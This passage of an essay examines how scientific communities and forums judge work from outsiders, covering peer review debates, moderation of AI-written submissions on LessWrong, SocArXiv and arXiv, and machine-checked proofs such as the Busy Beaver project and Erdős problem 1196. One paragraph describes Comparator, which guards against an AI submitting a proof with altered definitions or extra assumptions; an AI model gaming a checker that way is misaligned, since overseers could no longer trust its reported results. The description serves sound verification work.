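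Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The economists could trace authors' careers only if the authors worked at American medical schools or held grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, so these newcomers were professional scientists, not amateurs. They came from neighboring fields, like the crystallographer who won a prize for solving a toxicology problem.

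Most of the evidence suggests that the stars had not been using their power to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that assess grants, and only three edited journals. Their eminence mattered more. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by about 18 per cent if the star had received more NIH money than the median, but by only about 1 per cent if the star had received less. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had seen who led the field and chosen to work on something else.

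The star's collaborators may have had a more direct influence. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14 per cent in subfields where few or none of these collaborators had served on NIH panels, and did not rise where more had served. Outsiders also seemed slower to enter subfields whose members worked closely together. These comparisons are only correlations, and some rest on small groups, so they are much less secure than the main result.

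Peer review can discourage people without a referee rejecting anything. Benjamin Mako Hill found that a website's moderators don't notice the good contributors who give up, and journal editors are in the same position. Deference to founders could also discourage newcomers to a forum from pursuing some questions.

### How sharing results can mislead a whole field

A field can settle on the wrong answer even if nobody in it is eminent, biased or dishonest. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a simple model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and developed it in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

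Suppose that doctors are choosing between two treatments. They know that the old one cures half of patients. The new one is either better or worse, and they don't know which. Zollman's simulated researchers then repeat the same steps:

1. Each researcher has some probability in mind that the new treatment is better.
2. Those who put it above 50 per cent give the new treatment to a batch of patients. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
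3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. They all update their probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and choose again.

Everyone might give up on the new treatment at the same time. Nobody would then be testing it, so there would be no new evidence to change their minds.

A small example shows why communication matters. Suppose the new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, but researchers think the rate could be either 60 or 40 per cent. Ten researchers each start out 60 per cent confident that the treatment is better, and each tries it on ten patients. Every cure multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. Since the odds start at 1.5 to 1, a researcher gives up on the treatment after seeing at least two more failures than cures.

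If all ten share everything, they all see the same 100 patients. They will all give up if 49 or fewer recover, which happens by bad luck about 1.7 per cent of the time. If they instead sit in a ring and see only their own results and those of their two neighbours, each sees 30 patients. For all ten to give up, no more than 46 of the 100 patients can recover, and the failures must be spread evenly around the ring. The chance of that is at most about 0.3 per cent. An unlucky run in one part of the ring discourages a few people while the rest carry on testing.

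Researchers in the ring learn more slowly. After one round with average luck, those who share everything are more than 99.9 per cent sure of the right answer, while those in the ring are only about 94 per cent sure. Bad luck will have led about one in ten of those in the ring to abandon the better treatment for the time being. In Zollman's own simulations, which ran for many rounds and gave the researchers different starting beliefs, groups who shared everything also settled fastest but were more likely to settle on the worse option.

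Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had suspected for decades that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer people had read the 1954 study, or more had been too stubborn to believe it, someone might have kept looking. But he doesn't recommend both remedies at once, because in his model researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree.

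Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied with *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the model with many other settings and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small batches of data, or two methods that are nearly equally good. The example above also depends on small batches. If each of the ten researchers treated 100 patients, the chance that full sharing would make them all give up in the first round would be less than one in a billion, so keeping them apart would only waste time.

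Their reply doesn't refute Zollman, but it makes it much harder to draw advice from his model, because nobody knows which settings describe a real science. Alignment may well be one of the hard cases, since it has been a small field with few decisive results. If so, there is reason to worry when all its members read the same front page, but the same worry applies to a science in which everyone reads the same two journals. The model also leaves out referees, false reports and bad arguments, so it can't show whether checking work before publication is worthwhile.

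### Whether to abolish review before publication

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright propose that papers should no longer have to pass peer review before publication. "Scientists themselves will decide when their work is ready for sharing," they write, in a passage that Danco (2020) quotes with approval in *Let's just get rid of peer review*. Other scientists would assess the work afterwards. Journals could survive as collections of papers that the community especially recommends, according to The Wire Science's reprint of Heesen and Bright's paper.

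They judge the proposal by its effects on knowledge. Some effects look clearly good to them, since results would come out sooner and scientists would spend less time satisfying referees. They find the evidence mixed or unfavourable on the supposed benefits of refereeing, such as sorting good papers from bad. They conclude that abolition "weakly dominates" the present system, meaning that it does at least as well on every count they can assess and better on some.

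The NeurIPS experiments support their case, since months of delay are hard to justify for a decision that would often change if the paper were reviewed again. But the argument covers only effects that somebody has measured. Authors who expect a hostile referee may check their work more carefully or never submit a bad paper, and researchers would miss this benefit just as they miss the outsiders whom a star scientist scares away. I don't think we should count such an effect as zero only because we lack evidence for it. The medical journals' records also suggest that editors and referees together sort papers fairly well on average.

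A published reply to Heesen and Bright, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that they ignore the downsides of changing the system, and that review before publication can protect authors from bias. A referee who doesn't know the author's name has to judge the paper, whereas after publication everyone knows the name and famous authors get most of the readers. Heesen and Bright themselves describe this problem in an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, where they explain that one success in a newspaper or journal makes the next one easier, so the advantage keeps growing. The objection is a good one against forums, where established users have stronger votes, but a much weaker defence of journals such as *Science*, whose editors and referees see the names.

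Refereeing may also bring unknown authors some attention. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examines 37,000 submissions to a medical journal and 551,000 reviews and invitations to review. It finds that a brief look at a paper through an invitation helps spread the paper's ideas. This hardly matters for a well-known professor, but someone like Waterston may have no way to reach any experts unless an editor writes to several of them.

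Few defenders now claim that referees keep out nonsense. In *A Defense of Peer Review*, Elton says he used to see peer review as protection against quackery but now calls that view naive, because top journals publish plenty of junk. He wants scientists to strengthen the system instead of replacing it.

The two sides disagree less than the word "abolish" suggests. In machine learning and much of physics, authors already post their papers online before sending them to a conference or journal for review. This gives readers most of the speed Heesen and Bright want and keeps the referees' criticism. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should have to organise that criticism.

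LessWrong has been trying something like Heesen and Bright's proposal for years. After their first post, authors there decide when their work is ready, readers criticise it in public, and a yearly vote picks out the best. Heesen and Bright expect that scientists would still have every reason to read and answer one another's work. Scientists probably would do so when the work looks important or comes from someone they know, but an unknown author's paper with a dull title might get no careful reader. At a journal, at least one person has to look at the paper, though at *Science* that person is usually an editor who turns it down.

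## The cost of checking, and submissions written by AI

Most people who assess unsolicited research use time they could have spent on their own work. A community can let anyone submit if submissions take a lot of effort to write or little effort to check. Forums long relied on the effort of writing. Someone who had spent twenty hours on an essay probably cared about it, and could reasonably ask a reader to spend two hours on it. With a large language model (LLM), the same person can produce a similar-looking essay in ten minutes, but the reader still needs two hours.

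### Hours per good post

Suppose a forum gets twelve submissions a day, a moderator needs two hours to assess each one fully, and one in fifty is worth reading. The moderators would need 24 hours a day to assess them all, and would work 100 hours for every good post they found.

They could start with a quick screen instead. Suppose a five-minute look lets through three-quarters of the good submissions and a tenth of the bad ones. For every fifty submissions, the screen takes about four hours and leaves between five and six to assess fully, which takes another eleven hours. Finding each good post then takes about 21 hours, and checking all the submissions takes less than four hours a day. But the forum turns away a quarter of its good submissions, about 22 a year, and nobody knows which ones.

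Now suppose LLMs multiply the bad submissions by ten, while the number of good ones stays the same:

| | Hours per good post, no screen | Hours per good post, with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One good submission in 50 | 100 | 21 |
| Ten times as many bad submissions | 982 | 187 |

Even with the screen, the moderators would have about 34 hours of work a day. The numbers are invented, and LLMs surely also help some people write good posts. But the moderators' workload rises with the number of bad submissions, and LLMs have made those very easy to write.

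### LessWrong's rules on AI writing

By December 2025, LessWrong was receiving about a dozen posts a day that its moderators thought were obviously written by AI. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these posts, roughly a minute each. When a user objected that drafting with AI was becoming normal everywhere, a moderator linked to twelve such posts from the previous twelve hours and invited the user to look for good ideas in them.

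LessWrong's 2025 rules allowed established users to write with an AI's help if they checked and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. This restored a little of the effort that LLMs had removed, though moderators could not measure how long anyone spent. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. An AI agent normally needed a human collaborator to vouch for its post, but it could publish alone if it had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

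The moderators enforced these rules fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else. In 2026 LessWrong replaced most of the rules. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. "LLM output" includes text that an LLM wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially rewrote. Authors don't have to mark light edits, code, or facts and arguments they found with an LLM's help. Software scans posts for unmarked AI writing and rejects those that score above a threshold, even those by established users.

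The moderators' reason is that a post should be its author's own testimony. If a reader asks why an author is so confident in a claim, the author should be able to answer. An author who let an LLM write the claim may reread it and find that they aren't confident in it at all. The moderators took the idea from the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, but they don't rely on its claim that there is no mind behind an LLM's words. They object because the words aren't the named author's own. Boyle's readers had to decide whether to believe a gentleman's testimony, but they could assume that it was his own.

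One moderator, who would have preferred stricter rules, was more concerned with authors vouching that what they publish is worth reading. Publishing a sentence implies this, whether or not the sentence states a personal belief. Another user agreed and called writing something oneself a "proof-of-work". This argument fits the cost model better than the official reason, because readers can use the author's effort as a sign of quality before checking any claims.

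Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the rules treated very different kinds of AI help alike. He dictates a rough draft, gives an LLM the recording with samples of his earlier writing, and edits what comes back. As he read the rules, he would have had to mark several of his most popular posts as AI writing, and he thought readers would have taken the mark as a sign to skip them. He suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a piece as fully as if they had written every word. A moderator answered that people, including many users with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true of their own posts.

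Another user's experience supports the moderator. He had Claude clean up his dictation, saw nothing wrong with the results, and was two-thirds of the way through a long series when the rules changed. He said he would be very sad to have to mark it all as AI output. Later he reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had left out too much for anyone else to follow.

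The moderators assured Nanda that his posts were fine because their detector had scored them zero. This was sensible, but it showed that the written rule covered more than they meant to enforce. Nanda could ask in public and get a quick answer from people who knew his work. A newcomer with the same habits would have to guess, and would also face a stricter standard.

### Labels, pauses and bans

The EA Forum, the main forum for effective altruism, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. According to the EA Forum (2026), this failed because some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has run each post through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and has labelled posts "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written"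 or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that posts with low scores, including some with a little AI text, get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing and can dispute it afterwards.

The label takes moderators almost no work and lets readers decide what to read, but it indicates only whether a person or an AI chose the words. One reader pointed out that somebody could copy an AI's mistaken research into their own words and get no label, while a writer who had carefully checked every claim in an AI draft would get one. Another replied that karma votes could deal with bad research. He wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and he couldn't tell that from the quality of an argument. A Pangram score is much more useful to readers who want human company than to readers who want reliable claims.

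SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, used to accept almost anything that looked like research. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Philip Cohen, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, push these papers towards other outlets, and give the team time to write a policy. Rejecting a whole subject is crude, but a moderator can do it after reading only the title.

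The resulting *AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use LLMs for translation, copy-editing and literature searches if they disclose it. It forbids them to use generated text verbatim, invent data from human subjects or list an LLM as a co-author. Moderators look for warning signs such as grand theories with fanciful equations. Unlike LessWrong and the EA Forum, SocArXiv won't let software make the decision, partly because it doesn't want an arms race. According to the policy, LLMs will learn its rules from their training data and help people write papers that technically comply.

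Before settling on these rules, SocArXiv received a paper that showed how hard it could be to decide what to accept. The paper was dull and unoriginal but coherent, with real citations and apparently competent statistics. Its author stated that AI tools had written almost all of the text, and offered to share a record of how they had done so. A few years earlier the server would have accepted it, but the moderators could no longer assume that someone who submitted a coherent paper had put much work into it.

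In May 2026 arXiv, the archive where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, introduced a harsher penalty for a narrower offence. Economist Writing Every Day reports that if a paper contains clear evidence that nobody checked an LLM's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, all its authors face a one-year ban. TechSpot adds that moderators must verify the evidence first and that authors can appeal. The rule should produce few false accusations, since a careful author doesn't leave a chatbot's remarks in the text, but it will miss anyone who deletes them.

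Open-source projects disagree about how much AI help to allow. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, began refusing AI-generated code in 2025, because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work and the legal status of such code was unclear. The Linux kernel's developers accept AI-assisted patches, but a person has to sign off on each one and take responsibility for it.

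Automatic tests help less with reports of security flaws, which an expert has to read. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many false reports written with AI that they stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The payments had given people a reason to send in many guesses that took little effort, since the reward for one correct guess could make up for the time spent on all of them.

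### Credentials as a quick screen

Checking who wrote a paper takes less time than checking the paper. Julia Romano, a licensed counsellor in private practice in West Virginia, spent several years developing a questionnaire to screen women after childbirth. She submitted a paper on it to PsyArXiv, a preprint server for psychology, but a moderator rejected it because a brief search had found no relevant peer-reviewed publications under her name. The moderator wrote, "We need to look at the author's expertise via past publications," and didn't discuss the questionnaire.

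Romano has three master's degrees, one of them in clinical psychology, and has published a book on recovery after childbirth. She counts as an amateur here only because she has no institutional affiliation and had not published in journals. In an essay on the case, she accepts that servers face real fraud but argues that such screens shut out practitioners and independent scholars in particular.

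SocArXiv accepted the same paper, and Romano offers this as evidence that a server can judge the work instead of the author. A moderator who thought they had handled the paper replied that they check credentials too, and look much harder at unknown authors than at established academics. This moderator gets through about 40 papers in a half-day shift, or one every six minutes if the shift lasts four hours. Colleagues often quit from exhaustion, and the moderator, who was burning out too, admitted to being "very sympathetic to credentialism at times". Romano disclosed at the end of her essay that she had drafted it with Claude, and one commenter wondered whether there was any point in answering a machine.

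The earlier example shows why moderators would be tempted to judge submissions by their authors' records. With ten times as many bad submissions, the five-minute screen left them spending 187 hours per good post. If they instead spent one minute on each author's record, and this let through 1 per cent of the bad submissions and half of the good ones, the time would fall to about 38 hours per good post. An overworked moderator would find this hard to refuse, though the forum would now lose half of its good submissions, most of them from people like Romano.

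Researchers built archives such as arXiv so that they could share work without waiting for referees, but arXiv now relies on journals to screen some submissions. After a ban, an author can submit only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed outlet has already accepted. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section also requires prior peer review for all review articles and position papers, because volunteers were receiving so many that AI had probably written. The section's rule does not apply to ordinary research papers.

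One of Romano's readers suggested publishing everything with a "trust profile" listing the author's verified identity, affiliation and publications. This would be fairer than a rejection, since readers could still open the paper. But readers are short of time too, so many would probably use the profile much as PsyArXiv's moderator used the search.

### The Busy Beaver project

In some parts of mathematics and computing, a machine can check a result, so the author's record matters much less. The best example of amateurs using machine checking is the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project to solve a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó set in 1962.

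The puzzle concerns Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. Each has a few states and an endless tape that starts filled with zeros. At every step the machine reads the symbol in front of it, writes a 0 or a 1, moves one place left or right, and enters its next state. Some machines eventually stop and others run for ever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the most steps that any five-state machine takes before stopping.

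In 1989 two German researchers found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, someone had to show that each one either stops within that many steps or never stops. There are nearly 17 trillion such machines, although many differ only trivially. By 2003 a Bulgarian programmer had reduced the unsolved cases to 43, but others found his program very hard to check.

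Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student in Ireland, started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022. People joined through its website and chat server, and many of the main contributors had no academic post. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which proves that machines of a certain kind never stop. The simplest detects machines that return to exactly the same situation as before and so must repeat forever. A bug could make a decider dismiss a machine that does stop, perhaps even the record holder. At first, members guarded against this by independently writing a second version of the decider and comparing the results.

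In the spring of 2024, a newcomer known to the others only as mxdys turned the whole argument into a proof for Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and confirms the 1989 record. That July the project announced the result, the first new Busy Beaver value in about forty years.

The other members could rely on Rocq to check the proof, so they didn't need to know whether mxdys was a professor or a teenager. The maintainer of xz, by contrast, had only Jia Tan's record to judge by. Rocq checked every step that mxdys wrote and would have rejected the proof if there had been a mistake or a trick in the middle of it. People still had to read the short definition of a Busy Beaver machine at the start and confirm that it matched Radó's puzzle. They also had to trust Rocq itself, but thousands of other users test it every day.

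### Erdős problem 1196

Liam Price was 23, had never been to university and had no formal training in mathematics. On 13 April 2026 he gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website devoted to the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He often did this to see what the model would come up with, and he knew nothing about the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. After about 80 minutes, the model produced a proof from his single prompt that specialists had been looking for since 1966.

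The problem is about "primitive" sets of whole numbers, in which no number divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number n in the set, where log is the natural logarithm. The prime numbers form a primitive set and score about 1.64, the highest of any. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers in a primitive set are very large, its score can't be much more than 1. The best upper bound anyone had proved was about 1.40, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman.

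The proof uses a random way of breaking numbers down. One divides a number n by a randomly chosen prime power, where each power of a prime p that divides n has probability log p / log n. For example, one can divide 12 by 2 to get 6, by 4 to get 3, or by 3 to get 4, with probabilities of about 28, 28 and 44 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, also run this process in reverse, so that it starts at 1 and climbs through a chain of numbers, each a multiple of the last. A primitive set can contain at most one number from such a chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each of the set's members add up to at most 1. For a large n, the probability that the chain passes through n is almost exactly 1/(n log n), which is what n contributes to the score. The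 score of a primitive set of very large numbers therefore can't be much more than 1.

Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which gives probabilities that match the scores less well. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that people had collectively made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

Price sent the model's answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge with whom he had solved easier Erdős problems. Barreto realised it was special and alerted experts. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto also had the proof certified in Lean, using software from the company Math, Inc. Lichtman found the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. Price and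 Barreto became co-authors of the paper with Lichtman, Tao and four others. The paper uses the same method to settle further open questions.

It is hard to say how much credit Price deserves for this. Tao raised the possibility of "survivor bias" in the comments on Thomas Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page on the website. People were running these models thousands of times on Erdős problems and reporting mainly the successes, so the proof might have been luck. Arb Research, a consultancy, then ran the same model on the problem ten more times, with instructions not to search the internet, and eight of the runs produced a proof. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the model's success, and almost anyone with a subscription could have done what Price did. His contribution was to try the problem and send the answer to someone who could understand it.

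In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) measured how often such attempts succeed on harder problems. They chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and let five AI models spend up to $300 on each one. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other models solved none. An amateur who worked through this list with these models would have failed on most of the problems, and without a mechanical check, someone would have had to read every confidently written wrong proof.

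Price's proof reached specialists because he knew Barreto and because the website let anyone post a solution where they would see it. A referee who got the same badly written text from an unknown 23-year-old might well have dismissed it as nonsense, as John Lubbock dismissed Waterston's paper. Tao's blog, What's new (2026), distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI tools had made the first two extremely fast in this case, but experts still had to digest the proof, which meant explaining it clearly and connecting it to earlier work and new questions.

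### What a Lean certificate settles

Until recently, a proof assistant saved readers far less time than people spent translating the proof for it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that earlier Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, because a formal proof is usually much longer than a human one. AI has greatly reduced this work. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes how mathematicians began in 2024 to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres in eight dimensions. Math, Inc.'s software later helped them finish the eight-dimensional case in five days. It then completed the much larger 24-dimensional case, over 200,000 lines of Lean, in two weeks.

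Proof checking must also guard against cheating by whoever submits the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's test used Comparator, a program that Lean's developers maintain. It starts from a trusted copy of the statement the model has to prove. It confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, with no altered definitions or extra assumptions, and then runs the whole proof through Lean's small central checker again. Users don't have to trust the proof's author, but they still have to trust that checker, Comparator and the sealed environment the programs run in.

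On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve formal statements, while the written proofs run to 249 pages. Only AI agents had reviewed the work when it came out. In May, by contrast, OpenAI had asked outside mathematicians to verify its model's answer to Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and they wrote a 19-page companion to explain it.

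Specialists have already begun to rely on such certificates. One of the August results answered a question in quantum information that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct before reading it, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version. He would have been unwise to presume the same of an ordinary 50-page manuscript from a stranger.

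In the forum example, suppose all fifty submissions were theorems with Lean proofs, and a person needed ten minutes to read each formal statement. Checking them all would take a little over eight hours instead of 100, and the moderators would not have to screen authors by their record. They would still need to decide which theorems were interesting.

The formal statement can also differ from the question people wanted answered. An AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of certain sets of numbers. Mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean correctly verified both proofs, but someone who knew the subject had to say which question Erdős had probably meant.

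Referees can judge more than correctness, but this takes much more work. First Proof, a test that used unpublished problems from working mathematicians, asked AI systems for ordinary written proofs. Thirty experts reviewed 39 of these proofs, with two or three reviewers for each, and assessed novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Testing each new system would take the same amount of expert time again.

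When Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, it used both kinds of checking. The Lean version of the proof passed Comparator, and two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof to understand it and relate it to earlier work. Claude had recommended that a human number theorist do this.

A mathematician can also let an AI do most of the writing without giving up responsibility for the result. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (2026), which follows up on the subject of Price's problem, used Claude Opus 5 to develop and check the proofs, write code and draft the text. The author then reviewed everything and took full responsibility for it. On LessWrong, much of that text would have to go in a marked block. Mathematicians can be more relaxed about who chose the words, because a reader who doubts a proof can check it or ask a machine to.
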